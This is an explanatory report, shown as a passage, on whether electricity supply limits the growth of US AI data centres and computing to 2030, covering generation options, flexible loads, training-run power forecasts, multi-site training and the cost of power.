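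Solar panels with batteries can supply a site without any grid connection. In a 2024 report on off-grid solar power for AI, Baranko, Campbell and colleagues estimated that a large system could be running in about two years, which is sooner than a newly ordered turbine would arrive. But panels average roughly a quarter of their rated power over a year. A steady 100 MW load would need at least 400 MW of panels, a large area of land, and enough storage or backup generation for nights and cloudy weeks.

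Grid planners count only the part of a plant's capacity that they can rely on at peak demand. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, lists the shares that the grid operator PJM uses: 95% for nuclear, 84% for coal, 78% for gas, 34% for onshore wind and 13% for solar. By that measure, the record 30 GW of solar that the United States added in 2024 counts as only about 4 GW. Solar power still saves fuel for the rest of the year.

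Restarted nuclear plants count for nearly their full capacity, but CSIS lists only three candidates. The 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania should return in 2028 under a deal with Microsoft. Palisades in Michigan (800 MW) was due back as early as October 2025, and Duane Arnold in Iowa (600 MW) was under consideration. Together they total 2.2 GW, about 4% of the growth in average demand that Berkeley Lab projects between 2024 and 2030. Upgrades to working reactors could add about 3 GW. Other closed reactors are too far into dismantling to reopen.

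CSIS expects no significant contribution from new small reactors until the mid-2030s. According to the IEA, data-centre operators' conditional agreements to buy power from these reactors still grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW by April 2026.

Keeping old coal plants open will probably matter more by 2030. In 2023, analysts expected 70 to 100 GW of the country's 188 GW of coal capacity to close by 2035. New capacity has to replace closed plants before it can supply new customers, so each delayed closure leaves more of it for data centres.

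### Using less power for a few hours a year

Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoon or coldest morning, and much of it stands idle the rest of the time. Suppose a grid can serve 100 GW and demand exceeds 90 GW for only 50 hours a year. A new data centre could draw 10 GW for the other 8,710 hours without new power plants. During the 50 hours, it would have to cut its use, run on batteries or backup generators, or move its work elsewhere.

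Norris and colleagues at Duke University made this calculation for 22 grid regions that serve 95% of US peak demand, using hourly records from 2016 to 2024. They added a constant load to each region and calculated how much of it the region would have to cut to stay within its past seasonal peaks. They then found the largest load that kept the cuts below a chosen share of the energy the new load would use in a year without cuts.

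| Share of the new load's energy cut | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with some cut | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 | 4.5 hours |

Cutting a data centre's annual electricity use by 0.25% is equivalent to shutting it down completely for 22 hours a year. Spread over 85 hours, the cut would average about a quarter of the site's load, and the site would keep at least half its power in 88% of those hours. Batteries are well suited to covering cuts this short.

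The 76 GW is larger than the 52 GW by which data centres' average demand grows between 2024 and 2030 in Berkeley Lab's central case. But Norris and colleagues warn against treating it as an accurate estimate of the load that could be added, because they did not model transmission lines. A grid with plenty of power overall can still have an overloaded line next to a new site. Their estimate is also based on past demand, and new factories and electric cars will use some of the same spare capacity. However, they assumed that each region can serve no more than its highest past demand, which lowers the estimate because planners keep reserves above that level.

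In Texas, the study found room for 10 GW at a 0.5% cut and 14.7 GW at 1%. The base case that Rosenberg and colleagues prepared for ERCOT has about 35 GW of new data centres opening between 2025 and 2030. If they peak at 45% of their capacity, as older Texan sites did, they would add about 16 GW to peak demand, slightly more than the room at a 1% cut. Flexibility could therefore make room for much of the growth in Texas, but only with more frequent cuts than the headline figure suggests.

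Few data centres operate this way yet. Ostrovsky remarks that they would already be doing it if it were easy, and SemiAnalysis expects on-site generation to prevail. The rules are also unsettled, because the US energy secretary told the federal regulator to standardise how large loads connect, but the proposal left many critical questions open, according to the Nicholas Institute's *Rethinking Load Growth* news page. Allianz reports that in early 2026 the Department of Energy used emergency powers to move data centres onto backup generators during peak demand. This suggests some sites can already leave the grid for a few hours, but grid operators can't plan around emergency orders.

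### Is electricity the main limit?

CSIS calls electricity the most binding constraint on American computing. It argues that developers now care more about how soon they can get power than about its price, and that large cloud companies can't get enough electricity for the chips they already own. The United States has added 172 GW of generating capacity since 2010, but much of it was wind and solar, and coal plants closed, so the capacity planners can rely on at peak demand has stagnated or fallen. CSIS concludes that the country has effectively no spare capacity and that each new gigawatt of data centres needs another gigawatt of reliable supply. It reports that over 80 GW of data centres could open by 2030.

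A Goldman Sachs analyst said in January that almost all US grids would lack critical spare capacity by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Sachs Warns US Grids Face Power Crunch by 2030* (2026). Allianz and Works in Progress also see a severe limit on supply, but they attribute it more to grid connections than to power plants.

CSIS overstates the energy involved. It says the 80 GW could use over 800 TWh a year, but 80 GW running continuously would use only 701 TWh, and at a 50% load factor it would use 350 TWh. Its claim about spare capacity is also true only at peak demand, as Norris and colleagues found.

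In a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Ho, Edelman and colleagues argued the opposite, that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think because it is a small part of AI companies' costs and they can pay a premium for it. For example, Works in Progress puts the cost of OpenAI's flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at well over $40 billion and its peak load at 1.2 GW. Spread over five years, $40 billion is $8 billion a year. Running at full load all year, the site would use 10.5 TWh, which would cost about $0.84 billion at an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

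At twice that price, the site's yearly cost would rise by less than 10%. If the chips had already arrived, a six-week delay would waste more than that by leaving equipment idle. Shutting down for 0.25% of the year would waste about $20 million. So it makes sense for an AI company to pay for expensive generators, batteries or flexible operation if that gets a site running even a few months sooner. Buildings last longer than five years, so the yearly cost of equipment is somewhat lower than $8 billion, but the conclusion is the same.

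In a 2026 overview for Epoch AI, Ostrovsky adds that American power generation stayed flat for decades because demand did, and that real electricity prices hardly moved. On that view, supply will probably grow once demand rises, even if AI data centres need 100 GW by 2030, compared with the 120 GW that all of US industry averaged in 2025. CSIS's own history supports the point, since American companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants between 2001 and 2005, or about 44 GW a year. That is more than four times what SemiAnalysis expects for 2026.

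Epoch AI's argument is strongest where companies can get power sooner by paying more, as xAI did by renting turbines. It is weaker for grid connections, because most operators process requests in the order they arrive. Works in Progress proposes auctioning places in the queue instead. Paying more can also secure a place ahead of other turbine buyers, but new turbine factories still take time to build.

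### What developers managed to build in 2026

Allianz reported in May that developers had delayed or cancelled half of the 12 GW of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) gave the same share as an upper limit, and Sightline Climate had earlier estimated about a third. These figures support CSIS, but they don't separate a lack of power from other causes, such as labour shortages.

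The largest sites kept growing, which supports Epoch AI's view. US capacity had already passed BloombergNEF's forecast at the end of 2025, and by Epoch AI's count in September, the record IT power for a single AI site was still doubling every ten months. Much of Epoch AI's view is still untested, though, because most of Stargate's planned capacity was not yet operating in April. It had 0.3 GW running in Abilene and six other US sites under construction, and was projected to total more than 9 GW by 2029.

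Electricity doesn't seem to be the only tight limit on data centres. If it were, chips would pile up unused and buyers would order fewer, but that hasn't happened on a large scale, and memory for AI chips is still sold out. A lack of power probably delays many sites by a year or more and pushes others to new places, while total capacity keeps growing quickly. Getting power could become harder from 2028, when developers who didn't reserve turbines early will have fewer ways to avoid the queue.

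Some regions have far less room for new data centres than others. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) projected that the ratio of data-centre demand to generating capacity in 2030 will approach 0.5 in Ireland and exceed 0.25 in Oregon, but stay below 0.1 in Texas and Japan. The study covers only six large companies, so it leaves out much of the planned building in Texas. Developers can still move to regions with more room, and CSIS notes that data-centre capacity should more than double in 29 states.

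Public opposition may be harder to overcome than a shortage of equipment. Martucci (2026), in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*, reported in September that local opposition and shortages of skilled workers and equipment were threatening even projects backed by large technology companies. Lawsuits have challenged moratoria on data centres as unconstitutional, according to a headline listed by the newsletter Faster, Please!

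Texas had been the main example of a state where power was easy to get. ERCOT connects power plants before it finishes upgrading the lines, on condition that they switch off when the grid is congested, and projects move through its queue faster than anywhere else in the country. In August, Governor Abbott paused new data-centre connections, so developers who had chosen Texas to avoid the queues elsewhere had to wait there too, whatever they were willing to pay for power.

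## How much would a shortage of electricity slow the growth of AI?

Even if data centres got no more electricity than they have today, AI companies could keep adding computing power, because each new generation of chips does more work per joule. The service form of the identity, turned round, gives the computing that a fixed supply of electricity allows:

computations per year = electricity use in joules ÷ PUE × computations per joule of IT energy

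If PUE stays the same, growth in computing power equals growth in electrical power times growth in chip efficiency. The efficiency of leading chips has been improving by about 40% a year. The table combines that rate with four growth rates for the power available to AI, starting at the end of 2026. The last column compares each case with growth of 2.6-fold a year, the rate at which the world's computing power grew in the latest year that Epoch AI has measured. At that rate, computing power would grow 46-fold by the end of 2030.

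| Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year | Growth in computing by end of 2030 | When computing reaches 46-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | 4-fold | 7 years late |
| 30% | 1.8-fold | 11-fold | 2.4 years late |
| 50% | 2.1-fold | 19-fold | 1.2 years late |
| 100% | 2.8-fold | 61-fold | 3 months early |

For AI computing to stay on its trend, its power supply would have to grow by about 86% a year. Most forecasters expect less. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by EPRI and Epoch AI, uses several methods to estimate that AI's power capacity will grow 60 to 70% a year, enough for computing to grow 2.2 to 2.4-fold annually. The IEA forecasts growth of 25% a year for AI-focused data centres, enough for only about 1.7-fold, but that category includes older equipment whose power use grows slowly.

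The 40% figure applies to new chips, and the average chip in service is older. If purchases slowed suddenly, the average age of chips would rise and efficiency would improve more slowly for a while. Scrapping old chips early would offset this. A site that replaced three-year-old chips with new ones would get about 2.7 times the computing from the same electricity, but it would have to buy a full set of chips.

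Better use of a site gives a one-off gain, after which computing would again grow only as fast as power and efficiency allow. Lowering the PUE from 1.30 to 1.14 frees enough power for 14% more computing, equal to about seven weeks of growth on the recent trend. Raising the utilization of inference servers from 20% to 40% would double their work, equal to about nine months of growth, and use a third more electricity. A site with a fixed grid connection could often supply that electricity because its servers are rarely all busy at once.

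### Power for the largest training runs

A shortage could affect training sooner than other work, because companies have usually trained each of their best models at one site. OpenAI used about 22 MW to train GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. Two years later xAI used around 150 MW for Grok 3. *Scaling Intelligence* projects this growth to 2030 with a simple formula:

growth in power = growth in computations ÷ (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

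Run length matters because a company that trains for twice as long needs half the power for the same number of computations. Computations grew 4-fold a year, run length 1.26-fold and efficiency 1.4-fold, so power should have grown about 2.3-fold a year. It has grown 2.2-fold a year since 2018.

| Factor | Past growth per year | Assumed growth per year to 2030 | Reason for the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
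| Computations in the largest runs | 4.2-fold | 4.2-fold (3.6 to 4.9) | Steady since 2018 despite large changes in the models |
| Chip efficiency | 26–40% | 33–52% | Average of the two past rates; the upper figure adds a doubling over five years from 8-bit arithmetic |
| Run length | 26–50% | 10–20% | Runs already last about 100 days, and competitors release new models every few months |

EPRI and Epoch AI drew random combinations from these ranges. Power for the largest run grew 2.6-fold a year in the central case and 2.2- to 2.9-fold across most of the combinations. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, the largest run would need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030.

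The forecast grows faster than the past trend mainly because it assumes that runs lengthen by only 15% a year, which turns a 100-day run into a 200-day run by 2030. If run length kept growing by 26% a year, the run would last about 320 days and need 37% less power. But earlier research cited in the white paper found that a run should never last longer than 14 to 15 months, because a competitor could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish at the same time with a better model.

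The formula also treats its factors as independent, though EPRI acknowledges they may not be. A company whose runs stop getting longer might build a larger cluster, as the forecast assumes, or it might accept slower growth in computing. If computations grew 3-fold a year instead of 4.2-fold, the largest run would need only about 2 GW in 2030. The white paper also leaves out limits on the power supply, so its forecast of 4 to 16 GW is how much power companies would want if they kept scaling at the old pace, whether or not they could get it.

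### How an older estimate has held up

In 2024 Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic) would probably be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times as many operations as were used to train GPT-4. Epoch AI compared four possible limits, which were power, chip production, training data and the delays in passing data between chips, and expected power to limit training first.

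If the trend continues, such a run would need about 6 GW. To estimate how much power a company could get, the researchers assumed that US data-centre capacity would grow from about 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that conventional computing would use 60 GW of it, leaving 30 GW for AI. The best-supplied company might have a third of that and use 80% of its share for one run, or about 8 GW. Allowing for uncertainty in each step, they gave a range of 2 to 45 GW.

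AI's power supply has since grown faster than assumed in the 2024 estimate. Epoch AI later estimated that the world's AI chips needed 25 to 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If 72% of that was in the United States, the country had about 20 GW, two thirds of the 2024 estimate for 2030.

The largest training runs have not visibly kept pace. The largest for which Epoch AI has an estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though AI companies now disclose so little about training that a much larger run may already have taken place. Reaching 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would take a 400-fold increase from Grok 4, or about 3-fold a year. That is slower than the 5-fold a year that Epoch AI measured from 2020, so the estimate is still within reach.

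The size of data centres is easier to check, because they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site was doubling every ten months. That is 2.3-fold a year, near the lower end of the 2.2 to 2.9-fold in *Scaling Intelligence*. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the record holder in November was a site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW. With cooling included, that is already within the range the white paper gave for a single training run in 2028, though companies seldom use a whole site for one run.

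Sites under construction suggest slower growth. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the largest that Epoch AI tracks, should reach 2.26 GW in the second quarter of 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would be about 3.6 GW by then. A larger site could still appear, because Epoch AI lists only projects where building has begun, and some companies have gone from empty land to a working site in under two years. A 16 GW training run, the top of the 2030 range, would almost certainly need several sites.

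### Training one model at many sites

Grid operators and utilities can supply 500 MW to one site more easily than 5 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility, said in 2024 that some places could readily support 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* tests whether splitting a training run across many sites would avoid this problem, using a design for a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites from Illinois to Georgia. Each site is next to a gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of capacity that is idle most of the year, and 4,800 km of dedicated fibre-optic cable connects the sites.

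The design relies on data parallelism. In each training step, a model processes a batch of text and calculates how to adjust its parameters to improve. Each of the 23 sites would process part of the batch, calculate its own adjustments, share them over the network and apply the combined result. Sharing the adjustments could take so long that expensive chips sit idle.

1. The run would process about 1.1 billion tokens per step. To finish in 100 days, each step must take about five seconds.
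2. To keep the delay below 5%, the sites must exchange their results in less than a quarter of a second.
3. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, so distance is a small part of the delay.
4. Sending the adjustments for a model with 72 trillion parameters takes most of the time. It requires 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, about 30 times the capacity of a modern transatlantic cable.
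5. At that speed, each exchange takes about 220 milliseconds, so the run takes at most five days longer than it would at one site.

The network would cost about $410 million, compared with around $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the chips. Companies have already tried smaller versions. Google trained its Gemini models across data centres in more than one metropolitan area, and Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two sites 1,000 km apart.

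The same design can be used to check the forecasts above. Ten gigawatts of 2025 chips could do about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 40 GW to finish in the same time. If efficiency improves 33% a year for five more years and the run lasts twice as long, it would need roughly 5 GW, which is close to Epoch AI's 6 GW and within the white paper's range.

The calculation leaves out some drawbacks of spreading a training run across several sites. More links mean more failures, the engineering is harder, and a company would need permits for cables across many states. A future training method that needs constant communication between chips might work only at a single site. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to start by filling the largest sites they can get, and to spread runs across sites mainly when they need more than 10 GW.

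Spreading a training run across sites also doesn't increase the national electricity supply. It makes small pockets of spare power usable, but the gas plants in the design are idle because the grid keeps them for peak hours, so the sites would have to cut their use at those times. If every region were short of power, using 23 sites instead of one would not help.

Google DeepMind (2026) described a method that lets chips of different generations and speeds work on one training run without harming the result. The method keeps old chips useful for longer, but it helps less when power is scarce than when chips are, because old chips use more electricity for the same work. Volunteers and small companies have also trained models over the ordinary internet, but Epoch AI judges in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* that they are unlikely to assemble as much computing power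 as the leading companies this decade.

### Taking computing from other uses

A company with a fixed supply of power can still train larger models if it uses less of it for other work. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity. A training run the size of Grok 3's, at 150 MW, would have taken 8% of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving customers. If OpenAI had put the whole research half into one run, it could have trained with about six times as much power as the 150 MW run. That increase equals nearly two years of growth at the white paper's central rate.

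Taking computing away from experiments and customers would have seriously harmed OpenAI. Most of its research computing in 2024 went to experiments, which companies use to find better algorithms, and serving customers brings in the money for the next data centre.

The leading companies can also take computing from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates how much five of them were using at the end of 2025, measured in H100-equivalents:

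| Company | Computing in use (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 | – | 38% |

The shares are based on a world total of 16 million from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which assumes that chips start running about three months after their makers sell them. If the lag is six months, the world total falls to 12 million and the five companies' share rises to about half.

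If the five companies have 38% of the world's computing, they could grow 2.6-fold by taking over all the computing that others use. OpenAI's computing has been growing about 4-fold a year. If all five grew at that rate while a power shortage limited growth in the world's computing to 2.1-fold a year, they would be using all of it in about a year and a half. In practice they would have to stop earlier, because Google and Meta need much of their computing to serve cloud customers and to choose what people see in their feeds. But the calculation suggests that a shortage would affect smaller companies, universities and ordinary cloud customers well before it slowed the leaders.

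In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's first Memphis site, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of the second, for up to $15 billion a year. The hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% between the start of that year and May, an increase that Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### Building in other countries

A shortage in the United States would slow the growth of computing less worldwide than in the United States, because companies could build elsewhere, but few countries could take much of that growth. The 30 GW that the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025 equals about 25% of all generating capacity in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Each of these countries could host a few gigawatt-scale sites, but not a large part of an industry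 whose power needs nearly double every year.

The largest project outside the United States on Epoch AI's June 2026 list is OpenAI's Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates, due to reach about 2 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, compared with 3.7 million for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. Gulf projects also face the risk of regional conflict. In April, after war broke out in Iran, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of computing but could disrupt investment from the region.

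China has ample electricity but is short of chips, partly because American export controls restrict what it can buy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2. Unless the controls change, China's spare power is of little use to American companies.

### What if electricity cost twice as much?

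Electricity makes up less than a tenth of the yearly cost of OpenAI's site in Abilene, as the previous section calculated, and three other sets of figures give similar results. Each row assumes a price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour and equipment that runs at full power all year, which overstates electricity use. The last two rows spread the cost of buildings and chips over five years.

| Basis | Yearly cost of computing | Electricity | Electricity's share |
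|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cloud bill in 2025, with an average of 1.1 GW | $16 billion | $0.8 billion | 5% |
| New Carlisle, 1.1 GW, $35 billion to build | $7.8 billion | $0.8 billion | 10% |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design, $240 billion to build | $55 billion | $7 billion | 13% |

The share is lowest for OpenAI because its bill also covers the cloud companies' staff, financing and profit. If the price of electricity doubled, the cost of computing would rise by the percentage in the last column. If that cost rose by 10% and customers responded with a price elasticity of 1.2, the highest of the earlier estimates for cloud computing and AI, they would use about 11% less computing, which is roughly six weeks of growth at the recent rate.

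A company that had to pay for new power plants as well as fuel would spend more. In 2024 Epoch AI expected the infrastructure to power a training run's GPUs to cost about 40% as much as the GPUs by 2030. Adding that to the 10 GW design would raise the cost by a quarter, which by the same elasticity would delay growth by three or four months. AI companies would therefore keep buying electricity at prices that drive other customers away, and the high prices would affect households and factories first.

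Money may limit the leading companies before electricity does. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI calculates that once the leaders have taken over the computing that others hold, quadrupling their own computing each year would require the industry to more than double its spending every year, even as chips get cheaper. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth. A shortage of electricity slows AI only to the extent that it keeps computing below what money and chip supply would allow, and by 2029 or 2030 these limits may be close together.

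### What slower computing would mean for AI's abilities

Companies would still train better models if computing grew more slowly, partly because algorithms are improving. These improvements cut the computing needed for a given quality of model about 3-fold a year, according to research that EPRI cites. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading open model from Meta with around a tenth of the computing, on a cluster that drew about 3 MW.

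Multiplying the two rates gives the growth of effective compute, a rough measure of progress. On the recent trend, effective compute grows about 7.8-fold a year (2.6 × 3). With no growth in power, it would still grow 4.2-fold a year.

Models tend to improve by a similar amount each time effective compute is multiplied by a given factor, so the pace of progress depends on the logarithm of the growth in effective compute. The third column of the table assumes algorithms keep improving at the same speed however fast computing grows. The last column assumes algorithmic progress slows in proportion to growth in computing, because researchers need computing for their experiments.

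| Growth in power per year | Growth in computing per year | Change in pace, algorithms unaffected | Change in pace, algorithms slow too |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4-fold | −30% | −65% |
| 30% | 1.8-fold | −17% | −37% |
| 50% | 2.1-fold | −10% | −22% |
| 100% | 2.8-fold | +4% | +8% |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that progress in algorithms depends on computing, but researchers who are short of computing have more reason to look for ways to use less. If power grows by 50% a year, AI might improve 10 to 22% more slowly than it has been, which would be hard to notice from one year to the next. A complete halt in power growth would be noticeable, but none of the forecasts in the earlier sections includes one.

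Models can also improve without larger training runs. Epoch AI (2025) found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than GPT-4.5, though Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse this. Companies can also get more useful work out of the chips they have. According to Epoch AI, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold.

A shortage would probably first limit how many people and companies could use the best models, and raise the price of using them. Training models and serving customers draw on the same power, so a company that couldn't get more electricity would have to choose between training its next model and running more copies of the current one.
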